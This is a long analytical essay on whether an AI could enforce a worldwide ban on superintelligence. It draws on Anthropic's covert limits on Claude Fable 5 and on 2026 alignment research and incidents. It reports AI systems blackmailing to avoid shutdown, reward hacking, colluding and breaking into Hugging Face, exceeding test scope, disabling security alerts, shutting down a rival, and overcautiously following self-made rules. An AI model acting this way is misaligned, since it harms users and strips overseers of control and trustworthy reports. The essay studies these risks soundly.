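In one real case, Anthropic used AI to restrict other people's work on advanced AI, though on a small scale and only within its own product. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 came with new classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and can stop the main model from answering them. If a request seemed to involve dangerous biology or hacking, for instance, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would see a notice.

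Anthropic also restricted help with frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced large language models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards, the company gives three examples:

- "pretraining pipelines", the systems that prepare data for the first and largest stage of training and run it
- "distributed training infrastructure", which divides training among many chips
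- "ML accelerator design", the design of chips for AI

A later list from Anthropic adds kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on those chips.

Anthropic's stated reason was similar to the argument for a blocking AI. It worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was unsure how severe these risks were. It also said that its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this rule technically would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

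The problem was that Anthropic had hidden these particular limits. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original version of the card, where Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

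Anthropic expected to restrict about 300 requests in every million. This is a small share of traffic, but nobody can work out either error rate from it without knowing how many of those requests came from people who were really building frontier models, and how many such people went unnoticed.

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits and said it would stop doing so. A spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that, from that week, flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers whose software sent requests directly to Anthropic would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. It kept the restriction itself, although Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could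 Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, thought dropping it entirely would be much better.

### Secrecy and false alarms

Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits is relevant to a larger ban. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". When it stopped hiding the limits, it warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

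An enforcer may have to choose between restricting more harmless people and leaving those it wrongly restricts unable to object. If it keeps its methods secret, it can leave more harmless people alone, but those it wrongly restricts may never find out. If it tells people when it has stopped them, they can object, but opponents learn what to avoid, and the enforcer may restrict more people to compensate, including harmless ones.

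Anthropic writes that it put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers ahead of their precision so that it could launch sooner. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of coding tasks, Fable 5 ran into a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The 20.9% figure covers refusals of every kind, and some of the tasks may have resembled real hacking, so it isn't the error rate of the limits on AI development. But most of the tasks in a benchmark for comparing coding models are presumably not attacks, so a refusal in one trial out of five suggests a lot of false alarms.

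Accuracy may improve with practice. By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considered the safeguards just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop was about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, with no separate figure for AI development. If Anthropic is right about robustness, it removed many false alarms without letting more dangerous requests through, a better result than the worked example's simple trade-off would suggest.

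Weakening a model in one subject also had side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits made Mythos 5 repeatedly fail at reasoning and show what it calls apparent distress. It says the version it launched did not increase that distress.

### Safety or market share?

Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or had been restricted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the policy "appalling". Openly passing requests to Opus 4.8 addressed much of this objection.

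Some critics still suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify "monopolistic behavior by labs". Interconnects made a similar point, asking why Anthropic had openly restricted biology and hacking but treated AI research differently. Anthropic's later explanation about false alarms is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive. The developers Anthropic considered unsafe were largely the same ones who might take its customers, so the rule slowed down both groups.

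*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the LessWrong forum, offers a partial defence. It argues that a company may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its reasons are partly competitive, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake. The first point seems right for an ordinary company, since few people think a business must help its rivals. But it is a poor defence for anyone enforcing a worldwide ban, who would be stopping rivals from working at all.

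Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, complained instead that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research, so AI would keep advancing while the balance of power shifted towards Anthropic. Fortune quotes his alternative, in which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research but would let everyone else have it. He thought the frontier would then, by definition, stand still, but somebody else could use the best model to build a better one. He was right, though, that an enforcer exempt from its own ban gains from every rival it stops, including those it stops by mistake.

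It therefore has less reason to fix its false alarms than its misses. Even if no one is dishonest, the system will gradually become less fair if managers always see the faults that hurt competitors as less urgent.

Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the problem wasn't that Anthropic made a bad decision but that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". Better accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, because even a perfectly accurate blocker would be enforcing somebody's rule, and people who never agreed to that rule could reasonably reject it.

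### The sabotage claims of November 2026

Five months later, some users accused Anthropic of still secretly spoiling their work. On 24 November the startup founder Pietro Schirano, who says he once worked for Anthropic on contract, wrote that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. He had built a tool that sent such work to models from OpenAI and Google instead. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied the next day that the company doesn't "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning when the model is in use. But he added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as kernel work, during training, which left the model roughly as capable as Opus 5.5.

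So Anthropic had weakened the model deliberately, though not in the way Schirano alleged. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by thezvi, mentions that the evaluation group METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Thezvi thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a risk threshold in its own safety policy. That is speculation, but it would be a third possible motive, besides slowing down careless developers and protecting sales.

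More accusations followed over the Thanksgiving holiday. The details are on Freedom Bunker, a site that reproduces many of the posts, and come mostly from the accusers. A developer called Astropulse reported that an image model built with Claude's help was still producing broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon was producing clean ones after 4,000. Arbus replied that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work.

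Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, asked Neon to look for sabotage by Claude in its code. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had intentionally sabotaged a system for estimating IQ. Kozloski published work logs about the skin-tone rules. A reader he had invited to check the logs pointed out that Claude had told an engineer about the change and noted it in one line of the summary for code review, but nobody noticed. Keeper says the rules also deleted other preferences mentioned alongside skin tone, so if a member asked for light skin and blue eyes, both preferences were deleted.

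On 27 November Arbus denied the general charge, writing in a post that Pearl quotes that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He said that, as far as Anthropic could tell, some of the reports were cases of "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it has made for itself during a long task. He confirmed that the hidden limits had operated for the first two days after Fable 5's launch in June, and said that screenshots of the old system card were causing confusion.

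None of the people who accused Claude of sabotaging work had run a controlled test. Several relied on Claude's own confession or on another AI's answer to a leading question. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* reports a warning from Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, that asking a model about its behaviour proves nothing, because models usually apologise when confronted after a disappointing session. Anthropic's denial isn't independent evidence either.

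A better test would give Claude and a second model two sets of equally difficult programming tasks, only one of which was useful for building frontier models. People would grade the results without knowing which model had produced them. Even this might not be conclusive, because a model could write bad kernels either because it lacked skill or because it was secretly doing so on purpose. To tell the difference, investigators would need to see how Anthropic had trained Claude. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, asked the company for third-party audits and said that its past conduct made it hard to trust.

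The evidence those users published doesn't establish deliberate sabotage. It better illustrates how a secret ban would affect honest researchers, who might blame every failed experiment on the enforcer. A blocking AI could also be overcautious. If it made up a temporary rule during a long operation and later treated that rule as part of its mandate, it could stop harmless projects that its builders never meant to forbid.

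### Enforcing a ban on everyone

Anthropic had a much easier task than a worldwide blocker would, because it owned the model and controlled how people reached it, so every request passed through its safeguards. It still had to collect a lot of information. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run the classifiers, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. The article also reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model as a result. A worldwide blocker would need similar access to the computers of people who never chose to be its customers, including foreign armies.

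The stakes were also lower. Someone Fable 5 wrongly helped with one request gained a little time, and someone it wrongly refused could try another company's model. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether an AI could reach the detection rates a worldwide ban needs, or about how states would try to evade one. It does suggest that separating allowed requests from prohibited ones is hard even for a company that wrote the rule and could change it at will.

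Anthropic also corrected its mistake within days. It had disclosed the limits in a public document, researchers were free to complain, and customers could leave. The operators of a worldwide blocker could publish their rules and allow complaints, but nobody could leave, so the operators would need some other reason to listen. An independent court of appeal could provide one, especially if it could order compensation for every false alarm. At a thousand false alarms a year, the court could probably hear every case. But it would have to tell people why the AI had stopped them, which could help those looking for a way past it.

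## Would the AI stay within its limits?

An AI that recognised every forbidden project might still do things nobody had authorised, either because it pursued its task too single-mindedly or because training had given it some other aim. The only direct evidence about this comes from much weaker models, and in 2025 and 2026 developers and outside researchers learned a good deal about how well those models keep to their limits.

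### How far the evidence reaches

Today's models can show which training methods work now and what kinds of failure remain. They are a much poorer guide to how an AI able to block superintelligence would behave, and their failures are more informative about that than their successes. If a model breaks a rule it plainly understood, then understanding a rule isn't enough to make an AI follow it, and greater intelligence wouldn't obviously help. A model that keeps the rule may have done so only because it had little to gain by breaking it, which would change once it had the power to overrule everybody.

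OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that the evidence behind the company's confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Testers can still at least compare models, because OpenAI found that models that did better in one of its tests also tended to do better in real use.

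Certifying that a model is safe is harder. A model that passes 300 tests in a row could still have a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. If a blocking AI with that failure rate had 100 real opportunities to exceed its mandate, there would be a 63% chance that it took at least one. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a failure rate of about 0.1%, and testers would need roughly 2,800 passes in a row to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence. The tests would also have to be as tempting as the real opportunities, and testers cannot give a model a real chance to dominate the world as an experiment.

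### Teaching a model the reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of training such behavior out of older Claude models.

Three tests measured how often an AI would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the tests was 22%. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%.

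Another set of examples looked much less like the tests. A user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself faced no temptation. These examples worked as well as the larger set with about 1/28 of the text, and the model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

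In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents that described their intended behaviour differently.

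This gives hope that an AI can learn the purpose of a mandate as well as its wording. In one test, a model with the goal of serving American interests learned that its new managers were about to wipe it. Models without the training on advice often reasoned that they couldn't serve those interests once they were wiped, so they should use blackmail. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of instrumental reasoning. After the training, a model reasoned that the new managers had a right to different priorities and that it should comply. A blocking AI would need much the same attitude when it had to hand over control.

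However, the training didn't always carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training. In one test, an older model also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This weakness is worrying because a blocking AI would have a new role and face situations no AI had faced before. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on more capable models, and they don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

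They also call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem", and concede that Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Their results show that some training carries over well and some plausible training doesn't, and they found out which does largely by trying many versions of their training data.

### Doing what the grader wants

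In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another AI, scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. When both lead to the same behavior, no one can tell from watching the model which it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a single reinforcement learning run, without any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained the first copy on invented papers, articles and textbooks stating, for example, that graders reward one programming style while users prefer another. They trained the second on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

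If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. In the experiment, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap stayed small.

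The same thing happened in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish its task without it. What the model thought the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can push a model toward this behavior, but not how often released models behave this way, because it tested unfinished versions of an old model. Højmark and colleagues point out that even if a grader never made a mistake, the model might behave differently where nobody was grading it, or where the grader no longer had any power over it. This is the most important point for a blocking AI, because operators could grade it for years before launch, but their grades might stop affecting its behavior once they could no longer retrain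 it or switch it off.

A later experiment had a more mixed result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks, but in ordinary conversations it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" and escape onto the internet. It complied only when the researchers told it that someone would grade its response and made the grader clearly visible.

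The model's bad habits didn't spread to everything it did, which is reassuring for ordinary chat use. But blocking superintelligence looks more like a graded task than a chat, because the AI would have a clear objective and opponents to beat, and its operators would presumably count the forbidden projects it had stopped.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents taking a test of hacking skills. Some had accidentally been given impossible tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.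 At first they asked each other questions, but soon they were mostly sharing ways to cheat.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. They were also trying to get past a scoring check that OpenAI apparently hadn't built.

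These agents had small, separate tasks, much like the series of limited requests that might keep a blocking AI from wanting lasting control. Nobody had asked them to gain power or given them a large, permanent goal. Yet hundreds of them combined their tasks into one big project that no human had approved, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Limited tasks may still be the safest design, but only if the operators can keep the agents from joining forces. The same is true of having several AIs check on one another.

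An honest agent would have reported that it couldn't finish the impossible tasks. A blocking AI may often have a task like this, because nobody can fully confirm that no secret project exists. If it treated "I can't be sure" as a failure it had to avoid by any means, it would always have a reason to search places its mandate didn't cover.

The investigators had difficulty finding out what had happened. They spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them mostly to a single week of events. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because people couldn't have read everything in time. They didn't notice the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said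 the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. The operators of a worldwide blocker would have far more activity to review, and might have only the blocker or a similar AI to help them.

### Other failures to stay within bounds

Claude models have also gone beyond the limits of tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, the model did things outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

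Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but they had set up the test wrongly and Claude could reach the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases among roughly 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That is about one in 47,000, compared with one in five for Mythos 5 in the institute's test. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, but a gap this large suggests that a failure rate from one setting is a poor guide to another.

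The testers were partly to blame for these four cases. Even so, a rule such as "attack only forbidden projects" doesn't protect anyone else if the AI misidentifies its target or mistakes a real operation for an exercise. A hostile state might deliberately cause such confusion, for instance by putting its chips in a hospital's data centre.

An AI can also misread a harmless instruction. OpenAI describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Its mistake resembles the overcaution that Anthropic blamed for some of the complaints about Claude Fable 5.2, but in this case the mistake made the system less safe. The UK AI Security Institute finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so operators can't assume they would notice a mistake like this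 in time.

Developers sometimes catch problems during training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat for rewards, and undid three days of its training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. In April the company stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it reviewed them all. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, including broken tasks, wrong settings and ways to earn rewards by cheating.

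It is good that Anthropic looked for these faults and gave up some time to deal with them. But a leading developer had still been training its models on many faulty tasks. Anthropic was able to spend a month on the review. A government that found similar faults in the training of its blocking AI, while a rival was months from superintelligence, would be under much more pressure to continue the training anyway.

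### When low risk depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 estimates the risk that the company's own models might cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used internally. Anthropic called the risk low, up from very low in February, according to *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, an article from the Japanese technology site ITmedia. The article also describes a controlled experiment in which several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down one of its rivals. A blocking AI's whole job would be to shut down rivals, so it would need to understand very reliably which ones it was allowed to shut down.

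That October, METR published its review of Anthropic's reasoning, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but let METR publish it without redactions.

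If Yudkowsky is right that no AI could stop everyone else and still be safe merely because it is weak, this reassurance can't apply to a blocking AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims nobody has noticed, and a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it did. The overall risk is 0.1%. A blocking AI trained in a similar way, but with a 90% chance of succeeding, would pose a 9% risk. To bring that back to 0.1%, its developers would have to cut the chance of harmful aims ninetyfold, to about 0.11%.

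Other parts of Anthropic's case would also weaken. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but a blocker that had to sabotage secret projects would have these by design. It also expects safeguards to prevent much of the harm, though they might not hold back an AI that could defeat hostile governments. Its remaining claim, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, is based partly on experience with its previous models, none of which had anything like a blocker's power.

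Even ordinary models may soon be capable enough to endanger people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

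### Few safe chances to learn from failure

One reason for hope is that models now learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so developers don't have to teach those values from scratch. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough, argues that people can fail at alignment many times, learn from their mistakes and still be all right.

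His reason is that no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because new models need too much capital and improve too smoothly. That may well be true of ordinary models. But a blocking AI able to restrain a nuclear power for decades would probably need something close to such an advantage, so its builders would be deliberately creating an exception to his argument.

evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about alignment in the future. The post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic.

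Outside review is another reason for hope, and it grew quickly in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot review of the AI agents they use internally. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The October review of Anthropic relied only on the company's internal report, but METR also had extensive non-public data for the November review. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations into the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data.

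Reviewers like these could make a blocking AI considerably safer before launch, for example by finding a flaw in its training or advising against giving it control of weapons. After launch, they can help only if someone can still act on their advice. OpenAI could stop its agents and tighten its security after the Hugging Face attack because the agents hadn't taken control of OpenAI. A blocking AI that went equally far beyond its mandate might be able to prevent people from investigating it.

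On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, described the attack as a major warning shot and possibly the last. This is her personal view, based on how fast she expects AI to improve. With a blocking AI, the attack could be the last warning even if progress were slow, because that AI's first serious failure might be irreversible.

The builders could reduce this danger by giving the AI power in stages. It might track chips for a few years, then recommend inspections, and only later disable data centres by itself. At each stage people could watch for failures and correct them. This would probably reveal many ordinary mistakes, and it is much better than giving the AI all its powers at once.

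It would be less useful for checking how the AI would behave once nobody could overrule it, because somebody still could during every earlier stage. A few years of trials also couldn't show how the AI would behave over a mandate lasting decades. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that when agents work for long periods without human oversight, even goals that were well specified at the start may gradually shift, with only subtle changes in behaviour. Regular retraining might correct this drift if the AI still allowed it.

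## Could superintelligence be blocked without anyone gaining control?

A blocking AI might not obey and its operators might not step down, so the obvious precaution is to keep either from holding all the power. People have proposed giving the work to governments, spreading it among many institutions, or limiting what the AI may do and for how long. The difficulty with all of these is that stopping a determined state takes a great deal of power, and dividing that power makes it harder to abuse but may leave it too weak to maintain the ban.

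### Bans enforced by governments

In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the British one, which the campaign group ControlAI had written. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally or recklessly works towards one could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

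The ban binds the government too. Under this definition, an AI strong enough to overpower Britain would be illegal whatever its purpose, so the bill would outlaw the most powerful kinds of blocking AI along with superintelligence. The American bill may do the same. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, includes in its definition any AI able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

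The American bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. The head of the department would adjust the bill's threshold every year.

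Neither bill has become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government says it isn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs very rarely pass (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In the United States, the Democrats won large majorities in November, with 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

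Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar also wants a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and that he thinks it might win some Republican votes.

A national law wouldn't be enough, because developers could move abroad. ControlAI's draft therefore requires the British government to seek a worldwide ban. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, wants the United States to do the same. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls for bilateral agreements and for a policy by the United States and its allies to prevent and deter superintelligence anywhere.

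### Would rivals comply?

American and Chinese leaders have each suspected that slowing down would help the other. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, warning that rushed regulation would lose the race to China. It also reports that Beijing rejected calls for a slowdown, and that Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, says China sees such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

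Two months later the tone had changed a little. After meeting President Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) finds little detail about them in China's record of the meeting. A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

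Supporters of a treaty reply that cheating would be suicidal. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would build a superintelligence if it understood that doing so would kill its own people. Even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. Browne (2026) also argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

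This is a good argument about governments that share the belief, but many don't. A critic in Persuasion, an online magazine, thinks it preposterous that AI would develop its own goals and decide to exterminate people, and warns that a ban could block AI that helps to make vaccines. A president who agreed would not think that building superintelligence was suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on their website that a reckless government might build it if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The treaty would be easiest to enforce if every government thought building superintelligence was suicide, but it would also need little enforcement in that case.

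The proposals allow force as a last resort against governments that remain unconvinced. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty says that, if other methods fail, states have a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Members need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must help with reasonable measures or at least not obstruct them. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the risk of war and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the strike is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed target would respond.

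A coalition doesn't have to depend on the superpowers. eva b summarises a proposal for "middle powers" to jointly deter the development of superintelligence, including in the United States and China. This would spread power more widely than MIRI's treaty, but the members would have to threaten much stronger states, and a superpower could pressure them one at a time.

### How much policing would a treaty need?

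ControlAI's draft illustrates how enforcement could work within a country. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, what for. All suppliers, designated or not, would have to report suspected illegal work. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI without letting the company watch, but they could not enter private homes. The government could use information from monitoring only to apply the law and prosecute offences under it.

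Those limits seem reasonable as long as a dangerous project needs a data centre. If better algorithms let people train dangerous models on home computers, the exemption for homes would become the main gap in the law, and a government would face strong pressure to remove it. Worldwide enforcement would require similar powers in every country with enough chips, including some with weak courts and no free press.

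Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would hold most of the power. Each could veto important decisions, so neither could run the system alone, but if they agreed, it is hard to see who could overrule them. They might use inspections to hold back competitors or relax the rules for their own laboratories. This is still better than control by one unaccountable AI, because both governments can change their leaders and policies, and each has a reason to expose cheating by the other.

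A treaty could also gradually lead to a blocking AI. Inspectors would probably use AI to search records and satellite images, then to choose whom to inspect, and perhaps later to carry out cyberattacks when people were too slow. The member states would then be operating a blocking AI that none of them had voted to build.

### Sharing the work among many institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes a "pivotal process" as an alternative to a single dominant actor. To build his AI immune system, for example, some institutions might design devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, while others install them in their own countries. The finished network could be the same as one built by a single institution, but Critch cares about how the world reaches that outcome.

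He expects a shared process to be safer because it can happen in stages, without changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be more practical, because it would avoid the fear and mistrust he expects any unilateral plan to cause.

Yudkowsky answers that sharing the work doesn't remove the coercion. He asks who would control the drones used against leaders who resisted, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He says he chose the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

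Other commenters doubted that the network would work. To recognise rogue AI, it would need complicated software that took in data from many places and received regular updates, which would give an advanced AI many ways to hack it. The AI might keep the alarm silent until it had moved to shielded computers. Another commenter worried about false alarms across borders. If a system in the United States mistakenly detected a rogue AI in China and fired, the United States would have attacked China by mistake.

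Critch and Yudkowsky are partly answering different questions. Critch makes a good case that a shared process would cause less fear along the way, but doesn't promise that it would succeed. Yudkowsky is right that a network able to shut down any computer is extremely powerful, whoever built it. How concentrated that power is depends on who can trigger the shutdowns. If each country controls its own devices, nobody gains control of the world, but a government can leave its own secret project alone. If a central body can trigger all of them, it has much the same power as the operators of a blocking AI.

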